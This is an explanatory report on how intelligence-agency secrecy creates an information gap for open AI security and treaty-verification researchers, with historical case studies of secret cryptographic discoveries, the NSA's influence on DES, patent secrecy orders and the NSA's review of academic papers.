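# Intelligence-agency secrecy and what civilian AI safety researchers know about security and verification

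## What do intelligence agencies keep secret, and who is left outside?

Intelligence agencies are government bodies that collect and analyse information about foreign states, armed groups and other threats to national security. Some specialise in signals intelligence, which means intercepting communications and, where necessary, breaking the codes that protect them. Governments classify much of this work, restricting it by law or order to approved people because disclosure could harm national security.

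AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or a system acting against its developers' intentions. Much of it is done openly at universities, non-profit institutes and companies. A growing part concerns security and international agreements, including how a company should protect a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) from theft, and how states could check that a rival is respecting limits on AI development. Intelligence agencies have worked on closely related problems for decades, but the people who write the open proposals mostly cannot see that work. The result is an information gap between people with access to classified work and those doing open research. The gap can run in either direction, since companies and universities also know things that agencies do not.

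### The agencies and the two jobs of the NSA

The US National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War, matters most to this subject. Its *Mission & Combat Support* page lists foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity as two jobs within cryptology, the making and breaking of codes. Signals intelligence often means defeating someone else's protection. In cybersecurity, NSA staff keep US military communications out of adversaries' hands and produce the codes that secure the country's weapons systems. In June 2026, President Trump made the NSA's director head of the committee that sets security rules for government systems handling classified information (Hernandez, 2026, *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems*).

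The two jobs conflict over flaws in technology that everyone uses. Suppose an NSA analyst finds an unknown flaw in a popular operating system. If the agency tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer fixes it for everyone, including foreign targets, and the agency loses a way into their computers. If the agency keeps quiet, it can use the flaw, but any other state that finds it can use it against Americans.

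GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA, faces the same choice. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises companies and the public, and Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, described how the centre disclosed a major flaw to Microsoft. GCHQ staff use the Equities Process to decide whether to release a vulnerability or retain it. The process is meant to produce rational, evidence-based decisions, according to *The Equities Process*, a page by IPCO, the office that oversees British surveillance powers. In the NCSC's *GCHQ and the NCSC publish the UK Equities Process*, the two bodies acknowledge that they do not disclose every vulnerability they find. An outsider who reads good public advice from either country's agency therefore cannot tell how much its experts left out.

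China's Ministry of State Security handles both foreign intelligence and domestic counter-intelligence, and Western governments attribute many computer intrusions to it. AI researchers think of it mainly as the attacker a company would have to defend a model against. It also has secrets that Western agencies know only in part.

### Levels, clearances and compartments

In the United States, the president, rather than Congress, sets almost all the classification rules. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) still governed the system at the time of the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). That office, part of the National Archives, oversees classification across the government. The order sets three levels according to how much harm an official expects disclosure to do to national security: damage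 for "Confidential", serious damage for "Secret" and exceptionally grave damage for "Top Secret".

Only 1,661 officials held delegated authority to classify information for the first time in fiscal 2024. They must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause, and the information must fall into one of eight categories, which include cryptology, intelligence methods, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that bear on national security. Anyone with access who later summarises or paraphrases the information must carry the marking over to the new document, and needs no special authority to do so. This is called derivative classification, and it produces nearly all classified documents.

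The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. If a university mathematician independently finds an attack that the NSA has known for years, the order gives officials no power over the mathematician's paper, so the attack can be published while it is still classified at the NSA. By contrast, ideas about nuclear weapon design are "born secret" under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, even when the person who writes them down has never worked for the government (Galison, 2004, *Removing Knowledge*).

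A person must meet three conditions to see classified information. An agency must find the person eligible, which is what people usually mean by a security clearance. The person must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The person must also have a need to know, which means an official has determined that he or she requires the specific information to perform or assist in a lawful government function. Neither expertise nor a Top Secret clearance establishes a need to know, so a cleared specialist in Chinese hacking has no right to read about the NSA's work on encryption.

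For the most sensitive matters, agencies add compartments, formally called special access programs in the order. These have stricter conditions than the classification level alone would require, and the number of people with access must be reasonably small. In extreme cases, the agency may limit the oversight office's access to its director. The agencies' knowledge is therefore divided among many small groups, and Galison blames the barriers between them for problems in the agencies' own work, including the intelligence failures before the attacks of September 11, 2001.

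### How a secret becomes public

An official who classifies something must also set a date or event for its release, usually within ten years and at most 25. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified on 31 December of the year they turn 25, unless the agency has an exemption. Even without one, a cryptologic memorandum from 2026 could stay classified until the end of 2051. The Obama administration's list of exemptions includes information whose release would impair US cryptologic systems or weaken an intelligence method still in use, which covers much of what would interest a researcher in AI security. Exempt records can stay closed for 50 years and, in extraordinary cases, for 75 or more.

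Information can also be declassified more quickly. Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular document, but the request must describe it well enough for staff to find it, so researchers cannot request documents they don't suspect exist. The agency may also refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists if its existence is secret. Senior officials can also choose to release information. *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the president said one official, Bill Pulte, was free to do this at will, and that a former official warned careless releases could ruin the government's means of breaking into computers. Leaked information remains classified even after newspapers print it, which makes it awkward for people with security clearances to discuss it.

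The automatic rule works slowly in practice. In fiscal 2024, agencies reported the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff with declassification as a main duty. Each agency with a stake in a document may review it, and one can object after another has agreed to release it. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body, complained in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) that seventeen interview transcripts and a 7,000-word intelligence summary made for the 9/11 Commission were still classified, although the commission had wanted them released.

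### Who works on the outside

A civilian researcher here means someone at a university, institute, non-profit or company who works without access to classified information. University groups study cryptography, computer security and arms control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, has drafted proposals for an international agreement to halt the development of AI that would surpass humans. METR, another non-profit, evaluates what frontier models can do and how well developers' safety claims hold up. Safety teams inside AI companies have the best access to the models because they test them before release.

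Some organisations operate in both classified and open settings. RAND, a large research institute, does classified work for the US government and also publishes openly, so two colleagues there may know quite different things about the same subject. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian US government body, and Britain's AI Security Institute test AI models, publish some findings and can work with cleared partners. But people with clearances can't always share what they know with outside researchers. Their non-disclosure agreements can require them to submit writing for official review before publication, and a cleared scientist who spots an error in an open paper may be unable to explain what is wrong with it.

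Intelligence secrecy matters particularly to researchers who propose treaties, because a treaty needs verification, the process by which one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. States do part of this with national technical means, their own monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals interception. They don't need the other party's permission to use these tools, and they don't have to reveal how much they can see. The United States built satellites to watch for violations of the ban on certain nuclear tests, and Galison notes that this secret effort led to the discovery of gamma-ray bursts, intense flashes of radiation from space.

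### What kinds of knowledge are hidden

The secrets that bear on AI security and treaties fall into four kinds. Methods of attack include undisclosed software flaws and mathematical techniques for breaking encryption. Methods of defence include the design of military codes and how an agency detects intruders, which it hides so that intruders cannot adapt. Evidence about adversaries covers what a foreign service has stolen, what tools it has and whom it is targeting. Agencies guard this evidence partly to protect its sources. Test results on AI models are the newest kind. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the president had ordered a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities.

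How easily outsiders can work out a secret for themselves depends on the kind of secret. Galison takes from government classifiers a distinction between objective and subjective secrets. An objective secret, such as the number of neutrons that a splitting uranium atom releases, is technical and lasting, and anyone who asks the right question with enough equipment can find the answer. A subjective secret is short, easy to understand and soon out of date, and nobody can work it out from first principles, as with the news that two tanks have broken down.

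Methods of attack and defence are largely objective, so open research can rediscover them, even if it takes years. Evidence about adversaries is mostly subjective, so even a brilliant university cryptographer cannot deduce which laboratory the Ministry of State Security broke into last month, although the laboratory's own security team may know. AI test results fall in between. Outsiders can run a similar test only if the model has been released, and even then they cannot compare their results with a benchmark whose contents are secret.

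### Knowing, not suspecting, and being misled

An outsider may know that something is hidden. In the Galison and Cohen interview in *Public Culture*, Galison recalls that the Allies stopped publishing on nuclear fission around the Second World War, and that the Germans learned a great deal from the absence of articles. But the absence did not reveal the withheld research. In *Removing Knowledge*, he says the scientists' silence kept German physicists using heavy water to slow neutrons, when graphite was far more useful. Many accounts also blame a faulty German measurement of graphite, so secrecy may be only part of the explanation.

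Outsiders may also not suspect that secret knowledge exists. Galison mentions radio astronomers who discovered that the NSA and the agency that runs US spy satellites had long understood important things about the astronomers' own best instruments, though nothing in the open literature had suggested that anything was missing.

The worst position is to hold a false belief that someone planted, such as that an encryption standard is sound when an agency has put a backdoor in it (a deliberately hidden weakness that lets those who know of it bypass the protection). An engineer who holds such a belief may remove other safeguards because of it. An engineer who knows of a gap can allow for it by using longer keys or a second, independent safeguard, and general caution may still protect one who suspects nothing.

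### How much is classified

Galison made the best-known attempt to measure the hidden literature. He estimated that the classified world is five to ten times the size of the open literature that reaches libraries. He also compared the two in several ways, and the ratios below follow from his figures.

| Measure | Classified | Open | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages added in 2001 | about 330 million | about 60 million, in all Harvard libraries | about 5.5 |
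| Pages held | 4 to 8 billion | 7.5 billion, in the Library of Congress | about 0.5 to 1 |
| People | 4 million with clearances | 500,000 US college professors | 8 |

He admits that the estimate is rough, writing that nobody has a very good idea of the number of documents and that experts disagree by several orders of magnitude. His own figure for holdings amounts to about one Library of Congress, which does not support a ratio of five to ten. He also divides the $5.5 billion spent on secrecy each year by $0.30 per document and gets 7.5 billion pages. The division gives about 18 billion documents, or more than 180 billion pages at his ten pages each. The yearly figure is just as sensitive to its assumptions. It is based on 33 million classification decisions at ten pages each, and at the three pages per document that a government commission estimated in 1994, the ratio drops from 5.5 to below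 2. The comparison of people is even looser, since a clearance holder may be a guard or a mechanic.

Page counts are a poor measure of knowledge. More than 99% of the classification decisions in 2001 were derivative, meaning that they reused information already classified. The totals also vary widely. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Report to the President 2004* lists 15.6 million decisions for that year, about half the number for 2001. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, agencies reported 49 million derivative decisions for 2017 but only 58,501 original ones, less than a quarter of the 2001 figure for original decisions. The oversight office then stopped reporting government-wide numbers because the agencies' data were too poor and inconsistent to use.

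## How far ahead of open research have the agencies been?

Dates measure the agencies' lead better than page counts do. When an agency releases an old paper or a designer explains an old decision, outsiders can compare the year of the secret discovery with the year open researchers published it. Cryptography suits this comparison because its secrets are mostly objective, and university mathematicians have often rediscovered them over the past fifty years.

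### GCHQ and public-key encryption

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, such as a long random number, to scramble and unscramble them. Armed forces had to produce, deliver and guard these keys in huge numbers. James Ellis worked at the Communications-Electronics Security Group, the part of GCHQ that made codes for the British government. In his 1987 account, *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalled that he and everyone else had thought secure communication without a shared secret was plainly impossible.

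Ellis changed his mind after reading a Bell Telephone report dated October 1944. Its unknown author proposed that the recipient of a telephone call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the recipient could subtract it, having made it. Ellis saw that this works because the recipient takes part in the encryption, and he wondered whether written messages could work the same way. One night in bed, he thought of a proof that they could.

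Ellis imagined three enormous look-up tables that anyone may own. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in one table to get x, and sends x. The sender looks up x together with the message in another table and sends back the result, z. The recipient then looks up z together with k in the last table, whose entries can be chosen so that the answer is always the message. If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper who sees x and z cannot work out k. In today's terms, x is the public key and k is the private key. Ellis wrote this up in January 1970. He had proved that the idea was possible, but he had no usable method because nobody could build such tables.

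His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends only the product, N. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power N, and sends the remainder after dividing by N. Decrypting the message requires the two primes, which are very hard to recover if N is large enough. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published a slightly more general version, now known as RSA, in April 1977.

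Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key while others listen. Suppose both know the numbers 3 and 17. The first secretly picks 4, raises 3 to the power 4 to get 81, divides by 17, and sends the remainder, 13. The second secretly picks 7 and by the same steps sends 11. The first then raises 11 to the power 4, and the second raises 13 to the power 7. Each divides by 17 and gets the same remainder, 4, which is their key. An eavesdropper would have to work out which power of 3 gave 13, which is called finding a discrete logarithm. That takes seconds here, but if a well-chosen 600-digit number replaces 17, the published methods for ordinary computers are far too slow. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published this method in November 1976, five months after a conference paper in which they suggested the general idea of public-key encryption.

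Ellis explained the secrecy as the custom of his profession, in which code-makers gain by telling adversaries as little as possible, whereas most scientists gain by publishing. Code-makers reveal a discovery only once "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy". GCHQ released his account in December 1997, a few days after he died (Schneier, 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*). By then the idea of public-key cryptography had been public for 21 years. The two papers Ellis wrote in 1970 stayed secret until 2016, when GCHQ's director published them alongside a speech (The Aperiodical, *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*).

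The claim to priority comes from GCHQ's own files, and a note attached to Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999) mentions doubts raised by the security researcher Ross Anderson. But *Going to war over prime numbers*, in Times Higher Education, reports that Diffie accepted that the British had made the same discovery in parallel. A Cryptography Stack Exchange contributor also found support for the dates in a December 1977 Ellis memo, which the NSA released under freedom of information law. The memo postdates the open publications, so it is weaker evidence than the 1970 papers.

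Nearly eight years after his proof, Ellis wrote that non-secret encryption was only then being considered for possible applications. Meanwhile, open researchers had gone further in some directions. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits Diffie and Hellman with introducing digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message, and Ellis does not claim them in his history. He conceded that nobody doing classified work had anticipated a family of public-key schemes that Ralph Merkle and Hellman presented in 1977, although those schemes turned out to be weak.

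### DES and the suspicious changes

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the data that passes between cash machines and a central computer. IBM's design became the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, after the NSA had given technical advice. Two things about that advice worried outsiders, and the first was the length of the key. According to an encyclopedia article in the digital library SolarSPELL, the NSA pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 binary digits, or bits, to 48, and they settled on 56. Each lost bit halves the work of trying every key, so going from 64 bits to 56 cut that work by a factor of 256.

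The other worry was about the S-boxes, eight small tables central to the cipher. DES scrambles a block of 64 bits in sixteen rounds, and in each round every S-box replaces six bits with four. IBM published the tables without explaining their design, and the NSA had helped to change them, so many people suspected a trap door.

The explanation came from open research around 1990, when two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful method called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a few chosen bits and follows the difference through the rounds. Wherever the key has a 1, the cipher flips the corresponding bit in both messages, so the difference stays the same and the attacker can follow it without knowing the key. Only the S-boxes disturb the difference, and they do so unevenly. For one S-box and one input difference, 8 of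 the 32 pairs of inputs produce the same output difference, while an even spread over all 16 output differences would give two. By chaining such likely steps, the attacker can predict the difference near the end of the cipher and, when the prediction is right, deduce bits of the key. Their paper *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* reports that the method broke an eight-round version of DES in minutes on a personal computer and beat exhaustive search on versions with up to fifteen rounds.

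The full sixteen rounds of DES resisted differential cryptanalysis far better than they would have with random S-boxes. Don Coppersmith, who helped design the S-boxes, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that this was because the IBM team knew of the method by 1974, under the name "T attack". After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design rules secret because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries.

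His figures allow a rough check of how well the rules worked. Under the rules, the attacker's best pattern has a chance of 35 in 8,192, or about 1 in 234, of surviving two rounds. It has to survive twelve, so it must succeed six times in a row, and the chance of that is about 1 in 160 trillion. Biham and Shamir needed roughly 160 trillion messages to attack the full cipher. The attacker would have to get the target's own machine to encrypt them all, which amounts to more than a million gigabytes of text. Trying all 72 quadrillion keys takes more steps, but attackers can do it on their own computers.

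Coppersmith acknowledged that he was defending his own work, but anyone can test the S-boxes, and they are strong. So the change that had looked most suspicious made DES safer, but the shorter key made it easier to break by trying every possible key. Both changes would suit an agency with very large computers, which benefits from a cipher that resists cleverer attacks but can be broken by a large enough search.

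In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui found linear cryptanalysis, which needs about a tenth as much text as differential cryptanalysis and does not require the attacker to choose it. Coppersmith described a stronger design rule that would have helped against this attack, but as far as he could remember, the IBM team had not used it. The NSA either did not know of the attack in 1974 or did not tell IBM about it.

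### Two cases from hash functions

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Two files with the same fingerprint are called a collision. Digital signatures usually cover only the fingerprint, so a forger who can make a harmless file and a harmful one that collide can move a signature from the harmless file to the harmful one.

In 1993 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a hash function called SHA. Two years later it changed the standard, adding a one-bit rotation to the step that expands each block of the file. The official reason was an unexplained technical weakness. In *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*, Chabaud and Joux recounted a report that the NSA had found a way to produce collisions, and in 1998 they published their own method. On the original version it takes about 2^61 steps, roughly half a million times fewer than the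 2^80 needed for blind search. On the corrected version it is no faster than blind search, and they took this as strong evidence that the change had helped. Joux produced an actual collision for the original version in 2004.

The NSA was therefore about three years ahead. If it had been much further ahead, it would probably have kept the flaw out of the 1993 standard. Florent Chabaud and Joux worked at an electronics centre of the French defence ministry, so the line between secret and open work is blurred here.

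The other case concerns an older hash function, MD5. In May 2012 security analysts found Flame, spying software that had infected computers mainly in Iran and spread by posing as a Windows update. Unnamed officials told the *Washington Post* that it was a joint American and Israeli project. Flame's makers had exploited a Microsoft licensing service that still relied on MD5, and used a collision to forge a signature that every version of Windows trusted. The Dutch research centre CWI (2012) announced that its cryptanalyst Marc Stevens had found that Flame used a variant of the collision attack that nobody in open research had seen.

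Closer study suggested that Flame's makers did not have the large lead that the attack had first seemed to show. In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed much of the method from the one forged certificate that survived. They estimated that an attempt would take about 40,000 hours on one processor core, or three days on some 560 cores, which a university group could manage. By their figures, the best published attack needed about 27 times less computation. They found "no indications at all of superior techniques", and free software that could carry out such an attack had been available since the middle of 2009. Flame's makers may have built their tool before then, since analysts found a possible early component dating from 2007. They may also have held back better methods, although Fillinger and Stevens saw no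 reason for this, since using public tools would have hidden the makers' skill just as well.

### The lead times, and the cases nobody sees

| Discovery | Known in secret | Published openly | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A public-key method based on multiplying primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
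| Agreeing on a key in the open | August 1976 in writing, earlier by Ellis's account | November 1976 | 3 months or more |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | 16 years or more |
| Weakness in the original SHA | 1995 or earlier | 1998 | 3 years or more |
| Collision attack used in Flame | 2010 or earlier | equivalent attack by June 2009 | none shown |

Averaging the last column would be a mistake. Under Ellis's rule for releasing secrets, an agency usually discusses a discovery only after outsiders have made it too, so every row ends with an open publication. If the NSA found something in 1985 that no university has found since, its lead is already more than forty years, but the discovery isn't in the table. Several of the starting dates also show only that a discovery had been made by then. Coppersmith's paper, for example, shows when IBM knew but not how long the NSA had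 known.

Most cases in which open researchers came first also go unrecorded, because an agency gains nothing by announcing that it learned an important method from a journal. Open researchers came first with Merkle and Hellman's schemes and possibly with linear cryptanalysis, and both cases are known only because an insider chose to mention them.

Skipjack is a fairer test because the NSA released the entire cipher, so outsiders could look for mistakes as well as foresight. The agency designed it for the Clipper chip, which encrypted communications, as part of a family of ciphers meant for all levels of classified data. Five outside cryptographers reviewed it by invitation in 1993, but its structure stayed secret from the public until 24 June 1998.

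Open researchers posted their first observations the next day, according to the dated list in *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998). Within about a week they had shown that removing 3 of the cipher's 320 simplest operations left a version that a personal computer could break in seconds. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) describes a more serious attack, which reverses differential cryptanalysis by looking for a difference that can never occur. The researchers found one that spans 24 of Skipjack's 32 rounds. Any trial key that would produce it must be wrong, so the attacker can discard that key. The attack finds the key to a 31-round version about four times faster than trying every possibility, but it fails on the full 32 rounds because ruling out the wrong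 keys takes longer than testing them one by one.

The safety margin against this attack was a single round. Perhaps the NSA knew the technique and gave the cipher exactly as many rounds as it needed. Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer, speculated that the agency had not known it, according to Wikipedia's *Impossible differential cryptanalysis*. In that case, Skipjack resisted the attack partly by luck. The design is consistent with both explanations, but it doesn't support the idea that NSA ciphers have a large safety margin that outsiders cannot understand.

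### Estimating a secret ability from its cost

Without waiting for disclosure, outsiders can estimate whether an agency could afford an attack by working out its cost with published methods and comparing that with the agency's budget. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues did this in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) for the key agreement method that Williamson, Diffie and Hellman had found.

Real systems use a very large prime in place of the 17 in the example above, and millions of servers used the same few primes. Most of the computation in the best published attack, the number field sieve, depends only on the prime. An attacker who has done that part once can then break each connection that uses the prime with much less computation. Server operators thought sharing primes was safe as long as each connection used fresh secret numbers. Open research had an information gap of its own, because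 mathematicians knew about this weakness but many of the engineers who built internet systems did not.

The costs in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* rise steeply with the size of the prime. A core-year is one processor core working for a year.

| Size of prime | Work done once per prime | Core time per connection afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | about 10 core-years | 10 minutes |
| 768 bits | 36,500 core-years | 2 days |
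| 1,024 bits | 45 million core-years | 30 days |

The team carried out the 512-bit attack and used smaller experiments and earlier records to estimate how much computation a 768-bit attack would take. For 1,024 bits, they multiplied the 768-bit estimate by 1,220, a factor they got from a formula for how the sieve's running time grows with the number of bits.

They then converted core-years into dollars. About $8 million would buy enough purpose-built chips to finish the sieve's search for useful numbers in a year. The next stage solves an enormous system of equations. Titan, then the most powerful American supercomputer, would have needed 117 years for it, so finishing in one year would take $11 billion worth of such machines. Earlier work on a similar problem suggested that special chips could cut this cost by a factor of 80, bringing the total to the order of hundreds of millions of dollars.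 The NSA could afford that, since the US budget for code-breaking and related work was $10.5 billion in 2012, and the following year's request included increases of about $100 million for each of two code-breaking programmes.

Breaking one common 1,024-bit prime would have let an eavesdropper read connections to 18% of the million most popular secure websites. Breaking another would have exposed 66% of virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links that connect offices and remote workers, and 26% of the servers that use SSH, a system for logging in to distant computers. The 66% covers only the VPN servers that negotiated with the team's scan, which were fewer than half of those that answered it, so the share of all that answered could be nearer 30%.

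Being able to afford an attack does not prove that anyone carried it out, so the team looked for evidence in documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. These describe a system that decrypted VPN traffic by listening alone and needed both sides of the opening exchange, just as an attack on the shared prime would. The NSA also planted software on some VPN devices, but it could read traffic from those without the opening exchange, so the planted software does not explain the system. The documents also mention a target of 100,000 recovered keys an hour, which fits less well. At 30 core-days each, that would occupy 72 million ordinary cores around the clock. The NSA would have needed special chips for this step too, or a method that took less computation, or many keys from each broken exchange. Adrian and colleagues said their explanation was not conclusive.

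Later results lowered the estimate of what the agency would need. According to Thome (2024), *Large-scale computations for PKC*, the 768-bit computation that academics completed in 2016 took about 5,300 core-years. That was roughly a seventh of the prediction, and multiplying by 1,220 again gives about 6.5 million core-years for 1,024 bits. The team eventually lowered its hardware estimate to around $13 million. Errors of this size are normal for the method. An estimate based on published techniques gives the most that an agency would have to pay, because a better secret technique would make the attack cheaper, and no budget figure would reveal such a technique.

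The NSA had recommended elliptic curve cryptography, which does not share this weakness, but gave no detailed reasons. The team explained on the blog Freedom to Tinker (2015) that security engineers hesitated to take the agency's advice after its apparent efforts to put backdoors in standards, most famously in the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

### Has the lead shrunk?

The table of lead times suggests that the agencies' lead has shrunk, from as much as sixteen years in the 1970s to three in the 1990s and none in the Flame malware. Part of that decline is an illusion, because long leads from recent years cannot appear in the table yet. If an agency made a discovery in 2015 and is sixteen years ahead, open researchers will not catch up until 2031.

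The evidence is stronger that the agencies' lead in ideas has narrowed. When Ellis wrote his proof, hardly anyone outside government worked on cryptography. By 1998, two groups were ready to start analysing Skipjack as soon as it was public, and they shared ideas as they worked. Other researchers could also check what they published, whereas a closed agency has to rely on its own staff for that scrutiny. In 2001, for example, Louis Granboulan found a fault in some of the attacks that one group had published.

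The agencies may still be well ahead in computing effort. As of February 2020, the largest RSA challenge number that anyone had publicly factored had 829 bits. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, records that Eric Lu factored the next, RSA-260, on 3 September 2026, and Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, gives its length as 862 bits. The open record for discrete logarithms on Thome's list was 795 bits. Both records are well short of the 1,024 bits that a state could plausibly have managed by 2015, although academics set them with spare computer time and without an intelligence agency's budget.

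New discoveries can now come from outside both agencies and universities. The NSA has urged faster cryptographic upgrades after AI companies privately told the US government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption, according to the Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

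## How have agencies steered what outsiders study and believe?

Besides keeping their own discoveries secret, agencies have tried to influence what outsiders could publish, buy and trust. They have blocked or delayed publication, shaped the encryption other people use, and withheld knowledge of software flaws.

### Secrecy orders on patents

An American inventor who applies for a patent gives the government a full description of the invention before the public sees it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, patent examiners show defence agencies the applications that match lists of sensitive technology. If an agency head believes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order. The inventor then gets no patent and may not describe the invention to anyone who doesn't already know about it. Breaking the order is punishable by a $10,000 fine and two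 years in prison.

In fiscal 1979 the patent office received 107,409 applications and showed 4,829 to the agencies, the House Committee on Government Operations reported in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The office issued 243 secrecy orders, of which 200 covered applications that already carried classification markings when they arrived, mostly from agencies and their contractors, and only 43 covered unmarked work.

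A secrecy order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it indefinitely. Orders needed no renewal during the national emergency that President Truman declared in 1950, and this exemption lasted until March 1979. One application from 1933 had been under an order since 1947 at the request of the NSA and its predecessors. Inventors had little recourse. They had filed 29 claims for compensation with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders, and no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified.

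On 21 April 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order covering a device he had invented to protect computers with encryption. A university foundation had applied for the patent. The order barred Davida, a graduate student and the foundation from disclosing how the device worked, under threat of prison, and gave no reason or end date. Davida also had to name everyone he had sent the work to, but he couldn't, because his department's secretary may have mailed his technical report to anyone who asked. Newspapers took up the story, and the Patent Office lifted the order on 15 June. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called it a bureaucratic error because the material had already been published.

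That same April the NSA obtained an order on a cheap voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radio. The inventors had to learn from their lawyers which agency had sought it, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. Inman said that his reviewers had disagreed about the scrambler and he had chosen to err on the side of national security. The order lasted almost six months.

Inman defended the system by arguing that patent applicants want to profit from an idea rather than share it, and said that Davida would have faced no order if he had published in a journal. Davida answered that his university spent its patent income on research. The law is odd in that it restrains inventors who seek a patent but not those who publish immediately.

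Patent secrecy orders are still in use. In the Federal Register (2025), the Patent Office confirmed that it must issue an order when an agency head makes the required finding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. Of the 674 new orders in the five years to 2024, the NSA requested only two, and 76 applied to private inventors. Outsiders can't judge the orders, since the government had not released its criteria when the Federation of American Scientists (2018) reviewed the system. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) knew of no inventor who had challenged an order in court on free-speech grounds.

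### The review of cryptography papers

Secrecy orders did not apply to journal articles, which by the late 1970s worried the NSA more than patents did. In its declassified history of the period, the NSA admits that it "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public".

One idea was to use the export rules, which treated encryption equipment as a munition. In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that speakers at its upcoming symposium might break those rules. He gave only his home address. Martin Hellman, whose work was on the programme, consulted a Stanford lawyer, who advised him that publishing cryptography research would not in itself break federal law, according to Stanford Magazine. The symposium went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities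 would stand behind them (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). Meyer's letter stopped no paper, but it left researchers wondering whether they could be arrested. A Senate committee found that he had acted on his own, although according to the NSA's history he had also been promoting the idea inside the agency.

Inman first sought a new law. His lawyers drafted a bill under which a government board could hold back cryptographic information for up to five years and violators could spend five years in prison, but Congress showed no interest.

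Agencies could also influence research through grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American university research, had begun sending the NSA its cryptography proposals for comment. The NSA's reviewers had already let through the most important one, Ronald Rivest's application, which they saw before he and his colleagues published RSA. Its wording was so general that the reviewers did not recognise a method their own profession was keeping secret.

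In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors, that it would not pay for parts of his next project. The NSA had judged that publishing the likely results would damage national security, and wanted to fund the work itself. Adleman refused, fearing that the agency might classify his results and end his funding if he objected. In December the NSF approved his grant on condition that he report anything that might need classifying and delay its publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it.

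The arrangement that lasted came from a nine-member study group that the American Council on Education set up in 1980. Its members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it had neither sought nor received security clearances and so could not assess how much secrecy was necessary. Instead, authors could send the NSA a paper when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would ask for any changes or delays and explain why as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee with two NSA appointees, but could also ignore the advice.

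By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in two, which it resolved with the authors. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reported that the agency was still reviewing papers when Ralph Merkle of Xerox wrote one on fast encryption in software. The agency said it approved about 93% of submissions. Xerox executives said the NSA had asked them not to publish Merkle's paper, though the agency had no record of reviewing it. One of Merkle's reviewers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 computer sites around the world.

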